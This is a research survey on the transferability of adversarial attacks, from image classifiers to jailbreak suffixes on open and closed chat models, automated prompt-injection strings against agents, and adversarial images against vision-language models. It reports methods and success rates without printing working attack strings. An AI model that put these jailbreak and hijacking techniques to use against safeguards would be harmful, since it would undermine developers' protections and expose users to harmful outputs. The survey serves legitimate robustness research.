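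Flatness helps only while the gap between the models is small, and someone who has only the proxy can't tell from its flatness how large the gap is. They can measure λ, but the proxy's broad peak looks the same whether the target's peak is 0.5 or 3 away. Gubri and colleagues assume that the target's surface is a shifted copy of the proxy's, which they consider most reasonable when the two networks share a design or belong to the same family. They also exclude a completely flat surface, because it would give the attacker no direction to climb.

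They looked for the shift by plotting the loss over a two-dimensional slice of image space for each of 500 test pictures. Each slice contained the original picture and two adversarial versions of it, made on different proxies. On average, the loss of a target with the proxy's design formed a hill shaped like the proxy's but in a slightly different place. The ordinary proxy also had a very sharp peak, which led the search to images fitted to that one network. The slices support the hypothesis, but they cover only two dimensions of a space that has one for every pixel value.

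### Flatter proxies

The main experiment in *LGV* started from ResNet-50, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet. Gubri and colleagues trained it for a few more passes through the data at a high, constant learning rate and saved the weights four times per pass. The average of the saved weights lay in a much flatter region: the top eigenvalue of the Hessian fell from 558 to 30. They then made adversarial versions of 2,000 photographs that all eight of their target networks had classified correctly, and counted the errors. Six of the targets show the pattern:

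| Target | Ordinary proxy | Averaged proxy | All saved proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 45.3% | 84.9% | 95.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 29.6% | 63.9% | 85.5% |
| DenseNet-201 | 17.5% | 44.2% | 69.3% |
| VGG-19 | 16.6% | 42.4% | 67.8% |
| Inception v1 | 10.4% | 31.5% | 58.1% |
| Inception v3 | 5.3% | 12.2% | 25.3% |

The targets are the same in every column, so a low success rate from one proxy is weak evidence that a target resists attack. A researcher who tried only the ordinary proxy would have seen ResNet-50 withstand more than half of the attacks, even though attacks made with a better proxy would have succeeded almost every time.

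The differences between rows partly fit the hypothesis. Using the averaged proxy raised the attack success rate by 39.6 points on the target that shared its design and by only 6.9 on Inception v3. In proportion, however, the gain on Inception v3 was slightly larger, because the rate there started very low. It more than doubled, but about seven in eight attacks still failed.

Flatness doesn't explain the whole improvement. Each saved network was flatter than the original, with an average top eigenvalue of 168, but attacks made on these networks individually transferred less well. Spreading the attack over many randomly altered copies of the averaged network raised success by 6.9 points on average, and spreading it over the weights saved during training did 16.1 points better than using the random copies. The directions in which training moves the weights also seem to matter. Directions taken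 from one training run still did better than random ones when the researchers applied them to the averaged network from another run.

In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) measured transfer throughout training. They trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 passes and divided the learning rate by ten after passes 50 and 100. Sharpness dropped immediately after each cut, and transfer peaked at the same time. For each of ten targets, the best proxy was the network between passes 51 and 55. With further training, sharpness slowly rose and transfer declined. When they moved the cut elsewhere in training, the peak moved with it, and without a cut there was no peak.

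An older explanation for this pattern was that networks learn robust features, which survive small changes to a picture, before they learn brittle ones. If so, a proxy trained on brittle features alone should become more useful as training continues. The researchers trained proxies on versions of CIFAR-10 that contained mostly robust or mostly brittle features. For both kinds of proxy, transfer rose and fell in the same way. This is evidence against the older explanation, but it doesn't prove that sharpness is the cause, because cutting the learning rate also changes other things.

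They then trained flat proxies using SAM with an unusually large search distance around the weights, 0.3 instead of the original 0.05. On ImageNet, with each pixel value changed by at most 4 steps out of 255, attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled ten targets 17.8% of the time on average. Averaging weights from the end of ordinary training raised this to 20.8%, and SAM raised it to 48.8%. Ordinary weight averaging may have helped so little because it stays in the same valley of the loss landscape. Training with SAM leads to different valleys, and the high learning rate in *LGV* also lets the weights leave the original one.

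SAM with the large distance improved transfer but made the classifier less accurate. In tests with the smaller ResNet-18, accuracy on ImageNet was 67.9%, compared with 69.8% with ordinary training and 70.3% with SAM at its usual setting. Better performance on new photographs therefore can't explain the improvement in transfer. SAM might improve transfer through some effect other than reducing sharpness, since Wen and colleagues showed that it does more than that.

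### Flatter adversarial images

An attacker can also look for a flat peak on a proxy that someone else has trained. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, modified the attacker's goal of raising the proxy's loss by adding a penalty for steep loss anywhere near the adversarial image. On a parabolic peak with curvature λ, the slope at distance ζ from the top is λ × ζ, so penalizing steepness favors low curvature.

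Finding the steepest nearby point would take too long, so the penalty uses the slope at a randomly chosen neighbor instead. With Inception v3 as the proxy, the penalty raised the average success of two standard attacks on seven other networks by 5.3 and 7.2 percentage points.

*Going Further* includes a test that separates the two kinds of flatness. Gubri and colleagues combined their SAM-trained proxy with an attack by Qin and colleagues that searches for flat regions around the image. The ImageNet targets and the limit of 4 steps per pixel value were the same throughout:

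| | Ordinary attack | Attack that seeks a flat peak |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proxy | 17.8% | 26.2% |
| Proxy flat in its weights | 48.8% | 56.2% |

The flat-peak attack added about 8 points with either proxy, and the flat proxy added about 30 with either attack. If both methods worked only by producing the same kind of flat peak, using one should have left less for the other to improve. Gubri and colleagues suggest that SAM gives the proxy more generic representations (the numbers a network computes internally for an input), while the attack avoids overfitting to any one representation.

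### Gradient similarity

Transfer also depends on whether the losses of the two networks rise in the same direction. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, measured this together with the proxy's smoothness. They computed smoothness from the top eigenvalue of the Hessian over pixel values, averaged over ordinary pictures, where a lower value means a smoother proxy. Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two networks' gradients over the pixels, *g*ₚ for the proxy and *g*ₜ for the target:

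similarity = (*g*ₚ · *g*ₜ) / (|*g*ₚ| × |*g*ₜ|)

The cosine similarity between the proxy's and target's loss gradients is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A small step of length ε along the proxy's gradient raises the target's loss by about ε × |*g*ₜ| × similarity, where *g*ₜ is the target's gradient. At a similarity of 0.14, the step raises the target's loss about 14% as much as a step of the same length along the target's own gradient.

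That is close to the average similarity of 0.141 they measured between ResNet-18 and VGG-16, both trained on CIFAR-10 in the standard way. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, and the cosine between two random directions in that many dimensions is typically only about 0.02, so 0.141 is well above what chance would produce.

The paper's title refers to a puzzle about adversarial training, the hardening method that Goodfellow and colleagues used. Attacks made with a slightly hardened proxy transfer better than those made with an ordinary one, but a strongly hardened proxy loses this advantage. Zhang and colleagues found that smoothness improved quickly under mild hardening and then leveled off, while similarity to the targets kept falling. The gain in smoothness therefore outweighs the loss of similarity only when the hardening is mild.

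In a comparison of many proxies across 24 combinations of target and attack size, the proxy's smoothness and its similarity to the target together accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in attack success on the target. Adding the proxy's accuracy and the attack's success on the proxy improved the fit by at most 5 points. Success on the proxy alone was almost unrelated to success on the target, with correlations between −0.16 and 0.20, probably because nearly all the attacks succeeded on their proxy. The fit also relied on already knowing the target's gradients and failures, so it explains transfer better than it predicts it.

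Neither measure is enough alone. On CIFAR-10, attacks usually transferred better from proxies trained with SAM than from proxies trained with methods that directly smooth the loss over pixels, even though the SAM proxies were less smooth. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the direct methods usually did better. Combining SAM with a direct method generally worked best on both datasets. The *LGV* procedure helped when applied to an ordinary proxy, but when Zhang and colleagues started from a SAM-trained proxy and continued with ordinary training at a high learning rate, the attack success rate on one target fell from 76.8% to 70.8%.

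Data augmentation, which often improves accuracy on new pictures, made proxies worse at producing attacks that transfer. With an ordinary ResNet-18 as the proxy, attacks fooled a ResNet-50 target 79.9% of the time. The rate was 31.3% when the proxy was trained with heavy mixup, which blends pairs of training pictures and their labels, and 19.5% with heavy CutMix, which pastes a patch of one picture into another. The strong augmentations that left the smallest gap between training and test accuracy gave the worst transfer. The methods that changed the labels reduced gradient similarity the most.

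### A theorem that includes the gap

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, put flatness and the difference between models into one bound. They treat making an adversarial image as a kind of training, in which the pixels correspond to a model's weights and the proxies correspond to training examples. An image that fools the proxies but not the target is then overfitted. They score an attack by its risk *R*, which is high when the attack fails, and prove that

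*R*(targets) ≤ *R*(proxies) + sharpness + *D*/*c*₁ + *c*₂*r* + *s*.

Sharpness here is the largest increase in the risk on the proxies when the adversarial image moves by up to a distance ρ. The discrepancy *D* measures how differently targets and proxies respond to images that work well on the proxies. The attack's average risk over the population of possible proxies is at most *r*. The positive constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ must satisfy a condition that depends on the proxies' losses. The last term, *s*, accounts for the limited number of proxies sampled.

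The theorem assumes that the proxies are independent draws from a population of models. It bounds the average risk over a population of targets, so the risk for a particular target can be much higher or lower than that average. The bound also holds only with a probability chosen in advance, because an unlucky draw of proxies could be unrepresentative.

In the simplest version, where the loss runs from 0 to 1, *D* is the largest difference between the average risk on the targets and on the proxies, over all images that work on the proxies. With *c*₁ = 1, the main step of the proof is then that the risk on the targets is at most the risk on the proxies plus the largest possible difference between the two. This is true, but nobody can calculate *D* without testing the targets. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can't, and use *D* as a guide to choosing varied proxies.

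The sampling term is also too large for the bound to serve as a forecast. It grows with the number of pixel values per image (268,203 in the main experiment) and shrinks with the number of proxies (200). If ρ equals the limit on the attacker's changes, the term is about 15, while the risk cannot exceed 1. Bringing the term below 1 would take tens of thousands of independent proxies.

In the experiment, the 200 proxies came from five networks of different designs, two of them hardened. Attacks made on them faced 31 targets, with and without the search for a flat peak:

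| Targets | Without flatness | With flatness |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 77.7% | 80.2% |
| Transformers and similar designs | 36.3% | 42.6% |
| Hardened convolutional networks | 24.1% | 24.9% |
| Hardened transformers and similar designs | 20.0% | 20.2% |
| All targets | 43.6% | 46.1% |

A basic attack using only the five original networks had an overall success rate of 22.2%. Of the 23.9-point improvement to 46.1%, only 2.5 points came from flatness, and the rest came from the additional proxies and other changes to the attack. Flatness made almost no difference against hardened targets. The shifted-peak calculation would give this result if hardened networks lie far from the proxies, but hardened networks may instead have fewer peaks to hit.

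### Flat weights and robustness within one model

A related claim concerns a single network: if it is flat in its weights, it should also be harder to attack. There is a simple reason to expect some connection. The first layer of a network multiplies pixel values by weights, and raising a pixel value by 2% changes the product exactly as much as raising the weight by 2%. More generally, for any change δ to a picture *x*, there is a change Δ to the first layer's weight matrix *W* with the same effect:

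*W*(*x* + δ) = (*W* + Δ)*x*, where Δ = *W*δ*x*ᵀ / |*x*|².

If no small change to the weights can raise the loss on a picture, then no correspondingly small change to the picture can raise it. But researchers usually compute sharpness from the average loss over many pictures, while an attacker needs to fool the network on only one. Suppose a change to one picture raises its loss by 5. If the equivalent weight change doesn't affect the loss on the other pictures, the average loss over 50,000 pictures rises by only 0.0001, so the network can look flat even though it is easy to attack on that picture.

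Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, studied networks trained for robustness and measured how much the loss on adversarial examples rises when the weights change. Flatter networks, where the loss rose less, were better at resisting attacks on new images. Because this is a correlation among networks trained for robustness, it doesn't show that flattening an ordinary network will protect it. Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing this. They found that training methods that flatten the loss over the weights also smooth it over the pixels, but only slightly and inconsistently.

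*When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses relative flatness, the measure that multiplies curvatures by the weights they belong to, to derive a limit on how much the loss can change close to a given input. The limit does not apply farther away. The paper also reports that adversarial examples often lie in large, flat regions where the network is confident and wrong, so the network's answer can be stable at an input with low sharpness and still be incorrect.

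### Obstacles to applying this to language models

The shifted-peak calculation is hard to apply to text because text isn't continuous. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but a language model reads tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed list, and there is no token halfway between two others. With open weights, an attacker can compute gradients over the numbers that represent each token inside the model. But most combinations of those numbers near a peak don't correspond to any text, so even a broad peak may contain no other usable input.

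The training data also differ much more between an open and a closed language model than between the image classifiers. The language models learn from different text collections and receive different safety training, and the closed model's developer keeps most of the details secret. In the image experiments, proxy and target usually learned from the same pictures, and even then small differences in training reduced gradient similarity. The standard ResNet-18 had a similarity of 0.141 to a standard VGG-16, but only 0.038 to one trained with mixup and 0.014 to one trained with label smoothing, which replaces each definite label with a set of probabilities. Despite the low similarity, attacks made on the standard proxy still fooled the mixup-trained target 69% of the time, and attacks made on the best proxy did so 94% of the time. The image results give no way to convert the differences between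 language models into an expected transfer rate.

Computing gradient similarity requires the target's gradients, which a closed model doesn't expose. An attacker doesn't need those gradients, and Zhang and colleagues also report effective transfer attacks on three commercial machine-learning services whose weights they did not have. But someone who wants to predict a closed model's failures cannot measure its similarity to the proxy, the discrepancy in Zheng and colleagues' theorem, or the shift *d*, so they have to send the attacks and count how many succeed.

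## Adversarial suffixes found on open chat models

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used automated search on open chat models to find adversarial suffixes, strings of text that make a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. Several closed chatbots also complied when sent the same strings. The result led many researchers to expect that a suffix found on one model would generally work on others. Later studies found much less transfer, particularly to newer closed models.

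### The 2023 result

The main proxies were two sizes of Vicuna, an open model whose developers had trained it on ChatGPT's responses. Zou and colleagues ran the search twice on Vicuna alone and once on Vicuna together with Guanaco, another open chat model. Each search used 25 harmful requests and looked for one string that worked on all of them. A fourth string combined the first three. The researchers then tested the strings on 388 requests:

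| Closed target | Plain request | Better Vicuna string | Vicuna and Guanaco string | Any of the four strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.)

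The plain requests serve as a control, as random noise did in the early image experiments. The targets refused nearly all of them, so most of the successes in the other columns must come from the strings. This conclusion needs a little more caution for GPT-4, which complied with 8% of the plain requests and with 13.1% when the researchers added a simple handwritten instruction.

Attack success rates range from 86.6% on GPT-3.5 to 2.1% on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 failed so often because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's responses, which made it partly a copy of ChatGPT. Attacks on image classifiers transfer especially well between a model and a copy trained on its outputs. By the same reasoning, they thought newer models might look safer than they were because nobody had yet searched for strings on copies of them. They proposed making such copies of Claude and GPT-4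 to test this. The paper reports that strings found on Llama models trained on Claude's outputs had the highest average success rate against a group of closed models, but the average doesn't show whether they worked better on Claude itself.

The choice of proxy seems to matter a great deal for Claude 1. Tests using only the Vicuna strings would have made it look nearly immune, but the string that also used Guanaco worked on more than a third of the requests. With only three strings compared, that string may also have done better by chance. On GPT-4, it did slightly worse than the better Vicuna string.

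The suffixes' success rate on the closed models peaked partway through the search and then declined, even though the suffixes were still improving slightly on the open models used as proxies. Zou and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting, which also limits transfer between image classifiers.

### A second look with 13 open models

In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), Meade, Patel and Reddy repeated the search on three sets of proxies from the 2023 study and tried the strings on 13 open models. They found three strings for each set and reported the average result, whereas the earlier study had often reported the best. They also subtracted each model's failure rate on requests without a string, so that a model that complies with everything would not count as jailbroken. A separate model, Llama-Guard, classified the responses as harmful or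 not.

Transfer was inconsistent. Some strings found on Vicuna worked on Guanaco 7B, Koala and MPT, but others failed even on models of this kind. On six of the 13 models, the average effect was close to zero for every set of proxies. Two other automated attacks showed a similar pattern. Strings found on either the 7-billion-parameter or the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did not work reliably even on the other version.

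The six resistant models belong to the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families. Their developers trained them for safety with preference optimization, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse responses. The other seven received only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses.

Meade and colleagues copied Llama 2 Chat by training its base model on the chat model's responses. The copy refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-optimized models did. But the search for adversarial suffixes overcame the copy's refusals within a few steps, while it had no success on Llama 2 Chat itself after 100 steps. A copy can apparently learn when to refuse without becoming as hard to attack as the original. Tests on such a copy would then show many failures that the original doesn't have.

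Whether preference optimization causes the resistance is less clear. Meade and colleagues trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data with both methods, and the two versions were about equally vulnerable. They suspect that the model was too small or the data too limited for preference optimization to work properly, and they accept that data and scale may themselves affect resistance.

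Other comparisons have the same difficulty. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that strings found directly on the model being attacked succeeded 5% of the time on Llama 3 8B and 77% on Mistral, and attributes the difference to Llama's preference training. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of 62.6% on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 39.9% on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open-weight model, and attributes the differences to size. Both studies compare models from different developers, so size, data and safety training all vary together.

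A failed search doesn't prove that no working string exists, and Meade and colleagues don't claim that it does. The search is also erratic. When they ran it on both Llama 2 models together, two of the three resulting strings had no effect on either model, whereas Zou and colleagues had reported a single string that made Llama 2 7B comply with 84% of new requests. More recent methods are more reliable. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on Llama 2 7B, using a separate string for each request. The 2023 method succeeded on 54% of requests, and two newer methods succeeded on all of them.

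Meade and colleagues reproduced the 2023 results on open models when they used the original requests and judge and reported the best of three suffixes. Llama 2 7B, for which the earlier paper had given no transfer rate, still resisted the suffixes. They concluded that the two studies' results differ mainly because theirs includes more kinds of model. Among closed models, they again found transfer to GPT-3.5 but little to GPT-4.

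### The refusal direction as a predictor

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied what distinguishes strings that transfer from those that don't. For each of four open models, they ran the search 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests, producing 10,000 strings per model. They then tried each string on the other 99 requests, a total of 990,000 tests per model.

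Their best predictor uses the model's refusal direction. To find this direction, researchers average the model's representations of many harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones:

*v* = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests.

Adding *v* to the representation of a harmless request can make the model refuse it, and subtracting *v* from that of a harmful one makes refusal less likely. If *a* is the representation of a harmful request and *a*′ its representation with the string attached, the string's push away from refusal is

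push = *a* · *v* − *a*′ · *v*.

A larger push means that the string has removed more of the component associated with refusal. The researchers estimated how the odds of success change when the push rises by one standard deviation, and did the same for the similarity in meaning between the new request and the one used in the search:

| Model | Odds multiplied by, for push | Odds multiplied by, for similarity |
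|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 13 | 1.9 |
| Vicuna 13B | 18 | 1.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.6 | 1.3 |

The similarity figures use each model's own representations, and the effect was even smaller with an independent measure of meaning. Similarity explained at most 5% of the variation in success. A combined analysis explained between 19% and 69% using three measures: the push, the alignment of the plain request with the refusal direction, and how far the string moves the representation sideways. The push had the largest effect in every model except Vicuna, where the alignment of the plain request mattered more.

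Most of this evidence concerns transfer from one request to another within a single model. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models only for Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Strings transferred better from Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama 3.2. The push helped to predict success on Qwen, but there were too few successes on Llama 3.2 to analyze.

Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same asymmetry between hardened and ordinary image classifiers. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) also fits the pattern, reporting that strings that succeeded 9% of the time on Llama 2 succeeded 15.5% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 17% on GPT-4. If the pattern is general, a string found on an easily jailbroken open model is weak evidence about a better-defended closed one, and a string that defeats a well-defended open model would be more worrying.

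As with gradient similarity, outsiders can't compute the push for a closed model. The evidence that changing a request's alignment with the refusal direction changes the outcome is also modest. When Ball and colleagues reworded requests, those that became more aligned with the refusal direction tended to be harder to jailbreak, but the correlations were only −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama 3.2.

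### Newer closed models

Two papers from 2026 compare the 2023 method with their own newer searches on closed models. Xu and colleagues used one string per method, each found on Vicuna 7B. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also used Vicuna 7B as the proxy for the stronger version of its method.

| Closed target | Study | 2023 method | The study's own method |
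|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 30% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 1.5 | Xu and colleagues | 4% | 6% |
| Gemini 2 | Xu and colleagues | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | Lian and colleagues | 31.3% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5 | Lian and colleagues | 0% | 18.7% |

The 2023 method still reached 30% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, close to the original 34.3%, so the decline comes mostly from the newer target models. Developers have also had time to prepare for this attack. Zou and colleagues gave OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic their preliminary results before publication, and Meade and colleagues point out that the developers may have patched their models since.

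GPT-4.1 is less of an exception than it looks, because it complied with 16.3% of the plain requests in the same test. The strings slightly less than doubled its failure rate. Xu and Lian used different requests and judges, so their figures don't show whether GPT-4.1 is more vulnerable than GPT-4 Turbo.

Every earlier method that Lian and colleagues tried on GPT-5 scored 0%, including two that adapt an attack to the target's replies. The basic version of their own method scored 1.7%. The stronger version scored 18.7% at the best of four settings and about 16% at two others. They say that a filter on Microsoft's Azure platform stopped some outputs after GPT-5 had begun to comply, although the filter message they reproduce identifies the prompt as the trigger. The 0% scores therefore measure GPT-5 and its filter together.

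Strings found by automated search also transfer poorly in prompt injection. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, searched for strings that would hijack an agent. They tested strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on seven other models. Success rates were between 22% and 36% on three larger Qwen models and below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate reached 7.7% with strings meant to work across many tasks.

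GPT-5 was still vulnerable to prompt injection in that study. An automated attack with direct access to GPT-5 succeeded in only 4.7% of attempts, but at least one of four independent runs succeeded on 30% of the tasks. Testing GPT-5 with only the strings from Qwen would have missed nearly all of these failures.

### Why one early success shaped expectations

The 2023 study tested five closed models from three companies, and the most vulnerable was the one whose outputs had helped train the proxy. Many of its open targets had no preference optimization, which put them in the group that Meade and colleagues later found easiest to attack. All the models are now several generations old. The paper reported the 2.1% success rate for Claude 2, but its abstract described the suffixes as "highly transferable" and named Claude among the chatbots they had worked on.

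The 2023 study also used a lenient test of success. According to Meade and colleagues, it counted a response as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases, but a model can avoid those phrases and still write something harmless or irrelevant. Tan and colleagues compared this kind of test with a judge that assesses the meaning of the response. Under the second judge, measured attack success fell from 93.3% to 62.6% on the small Qwen model and from 68.7% to 39.9% on the small Llama model. Lenient judging can't account for all the transfer, however, because Meade and colleagues used the same phrase test and still found no transfer to Llama 2.

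The most widely quoted rates also depended on choosing the best string after the fact. No single short string exceeded 47.4% on GPT-3.5, and the 86.6% rate counts a request as a success if any of four strings worked. For PaLM 2, the researchers also checked eight replies to each attack and counted a success if any was harmful, which allowed up to 32 replies per request across the four strings. Both counting methods overstate how well a single string that works on Vicuna predicts a failure in another model.

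## Adversarial images for models that read pictures and text

Many chat models accept pictures as well as text, and pictures look easier for an attacker to use because pixel values, unlike tokens, can change gradually. The largest study of whether jailbreak pictures made on one open model work on other models found almost no transfer. Researchers had good reason to expect transfer, because adversarial images transfer between image classifiers and some adversarial suffixes transfer between chat models. In 2026, however, pictures altered with the help of open models led new closed models to describe things that weren't there, and one group reported a jailbreak picture that works on several open models.

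### Image jailbreaks that stayed with one model

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked and tested more than 40 open vision-language models, including 18 they built. In these models, a vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a small network called a projector converts those lists into the same form as the language model's token inputs, and the language model writes the answer.

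The researchers looked for a single picture that would make a model comply with harmful requests of every kind. They used gradients to adjust the picture until harmful responses became likely, then tried it on requests they had held back. Claude 3 Opus, a closed model, scored how harmful and how useful the answers were. They attacked 30 models one at a time, and every one of them gave in, typically within 500 steps of the search. The pictures had little or no effect on any other model. None of the following made a difference:

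- whether the attacked model and the target had the same vision encoder
- whether they had the same language model
- whether the language model had received instruction or safety training
- whether the search started from random noise or from a photograph
- which of three collections of harmful requests the search used

Attacking several models at once didn't help either. For each of three groups of eight models, the search found a picture that jailbroke all eight in about as many steps as it took for one model, but none of these pictures worked on a model outside its group. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that a picture gives the search too much freedom. A suffix of 20 tokens allows roughly 10 to the power of 100 possibilities, while their pictures, with 786,432 pixel values each, allow about 10 to the power of 1,900,000. With that many options, the search can find a picture that jailbreaks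 all eight models but still relies on their peculiarities.

Adversarial images did transfer when the attacked model and the target were nearly the same. The two models started from identical weights and differed in one detail of their training. The attacked model scored about 87.5%.

| How the target differed | Score without the attack | Score with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Additional training data | about 15% | 40–60% |
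| Three passes through the data instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |
| Projector trained by itself first | | no transfer |

When the researchers attacked eight such near-copies together, the resulting picture worked almost perfectly on a ninth. The exception was again the model whose projector had first been trained on its own. Outsiders don't have a collection of near-copies of a company's closed model, so this method is mostly of theoretical interest for attacking closed products.

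Schaeffer and colleagues say that transferable image jailbreaks may exist, and that they lacked the computing power to try more elaborate searches. They also tested only open targets. Their result still matters for closed models, because two open models with the same encoder and language model have more in common than either is likely to have with GPT or Claude.

Niu and colleagues had earlier reported image jailbreaks that did transfer between open models. They counted any answer that didn't begin with a refusal phrase as a success, and they didn't report how often the same requests succeeded without the attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues sent one of the published requests, for a fake news article, to the same target model without any image, they got a nearly identical answer.

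### Changing the input and changing the representation

Gupta and colleagues offer an explanation that starts from two networks with the same behavior and different internals. Network A turns an input *x* into a representation φ(*x*), a list of *H* numbers, and its output is a weighted sum of them:

f(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*).

Network B stores the same information in different numbers. Its representation is Q⁻¹φ(*x*), where Q is any invertible matrix, and its weights are Qᵀ*w*. The matrices cancel, so B gives exactly the same output as A for every input:

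(Qᵀ*w*) · (Q⁻¹φ(*x*)) = *w* · φ(*x*).

An attacker who changes the input to *x* + δ therefore does the same damage to both networks, and the attack transfers perfectly. Suppose the attacker instead adds a change *d* directly to the representation. A's output shifts by *w* · *d*, but B's shifts by *w* · (Q*d*). These are equal for every possible *d* only if

*w*ᵀQ = *w*ᵀ,

which an arbitrary matrix will almost never satisfy.

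For example, suppose A represents an input as (3, 1) with weights (1, 0), and B represents the same input as (1, −3) with weights (0, −1). Both output 3. Subtracting 4 from the first number in each representation changes A's output to −1, but B's output is still 3 because its weight on that number is 0.

For larger networks, Gupta and colleagues calculate what happens if Q is a random rotation. The most damaging change of a given size to A's representation points along *w*. The share of its effect that reaches B is the cosine of the angle between *w* and Q*w*, which is as likely to be negative as positive, so half the time the attack pushes B the wrong way. Its average size is

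about √(2/(π*H*)).

For *H* = 4,096, the representation size in several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, that is 1.2%. The chance that at least a tenth of the effect carries over, in either direction, is below three in a billion.

Real models don't differ by random rotations, as the paper acknowledges, and training on similar data may make their representations more alike. The argument has a more serious problem when applied to pictures. Gupta and colleagues treat text as the input of a vision-language model and a picture as more like a change in its representation, because the picture reaches the language model only through the encoder and the projector. But pixels are also an input, so if two vision-language models computed the same function of pixels and text, the derivation would imply that image jailbreaks transfer perfectly between them. The explanation works only if the models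 respond differently to the same strange picture, which has to be shown by experiment.

### Tests on classifiers, language models and vision-language models

Gupta and colleagues trained ten copies of the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, differing only in their random seeds. Pixel changes designed to fool some of the copies worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others. Changes to the internal representations fooled the attacked copies but rarely the others. The occasional successes on other copies came from changes at the first layer, where the copies may not have diverged much.

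The experiment on language models used soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed to the model in place of the representations of real tokens. It optimized soft prompts on eight open models and tested each on other models with representations of the same size. Almost none transferred. But the search for soft prompts was unstable and often produced weak attacks even on the model it was run on, so this test is less conclusive than the one on classifiers. The comparison with text also relies on the 2023 suffix results rather than a new experiment.

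For vision-language models, the researchers instead looked for text attacks that transfer. They took 16 models from the family that Schaeffer and colleagues had used, searched for suffixes on two at a time, and tested the suffixes on the other 14. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the target and tended to be higher when the target had the same language model as the models used in the search. The vision encoder made little difference, as expected in a test without pictures. The experiment shows that text attacks can transfer between models where image attacks had failed, but it mainly tests the language models inside them.

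Attacks on representations did transfer between models whose representations were already similar. The original and twelve fine-tuned copies of one small Llama model had representations with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for unrelated models. Soft prompts regularly transferred between these thirteen models.

The researchers also tried altering a picture's representation after it had passed through the projector. These attacks transferred between vision-language models, even though the same kind of attack on the pixels had not. This suggests that the projector blocks transfer, which fits the earlier finding that training the projector separately was enough to stop an image jailbreak from transferring between otherwise near-identical models. Attacking the representation directly doesn't help an attacker much, because users of a closed product can send it pictures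 but can't alter the projector's output.

All these models add vision to an existing language model through a projector. According to Gupta and colleagues, most of the largest models instead process pictures and text together from the start. Rando and colleagues had also found poor transfer between a few open models of that kind, but nobody outside the companies knows how closely these open models resemble the closed ones.

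### Closed models that misdescribe pictures

Other researchers pursue a more modest goal: altering a photograph slightly so that a model describes a different one. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 unrelated target pictures. They changed each pixel value by at most 16 steps out of 255, so that five open models would represent the photograph much as they represent the target picture. Then they asked closed models to describe each altered photograph in a sentence. They counted an attack as a success if a judge model rated this description at least roughly similar (above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) to the closed model's description of the target picture.

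| Closed model | M-Attack, a method from 2025 | Wang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.0% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 27.9% | 70.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 44.2% | 69.2% |
| Claude 4.7 | 52.7% | 76.5% |

The targets were random pictures, so a description should hardly ever match by accident. Two weaker attacks in the same comparison support this, since they succeeded at most 1% of the time on every closed model. The base rate is therefore close to zero, and nearly all of the 60 to 90% success rate comes from the attack.

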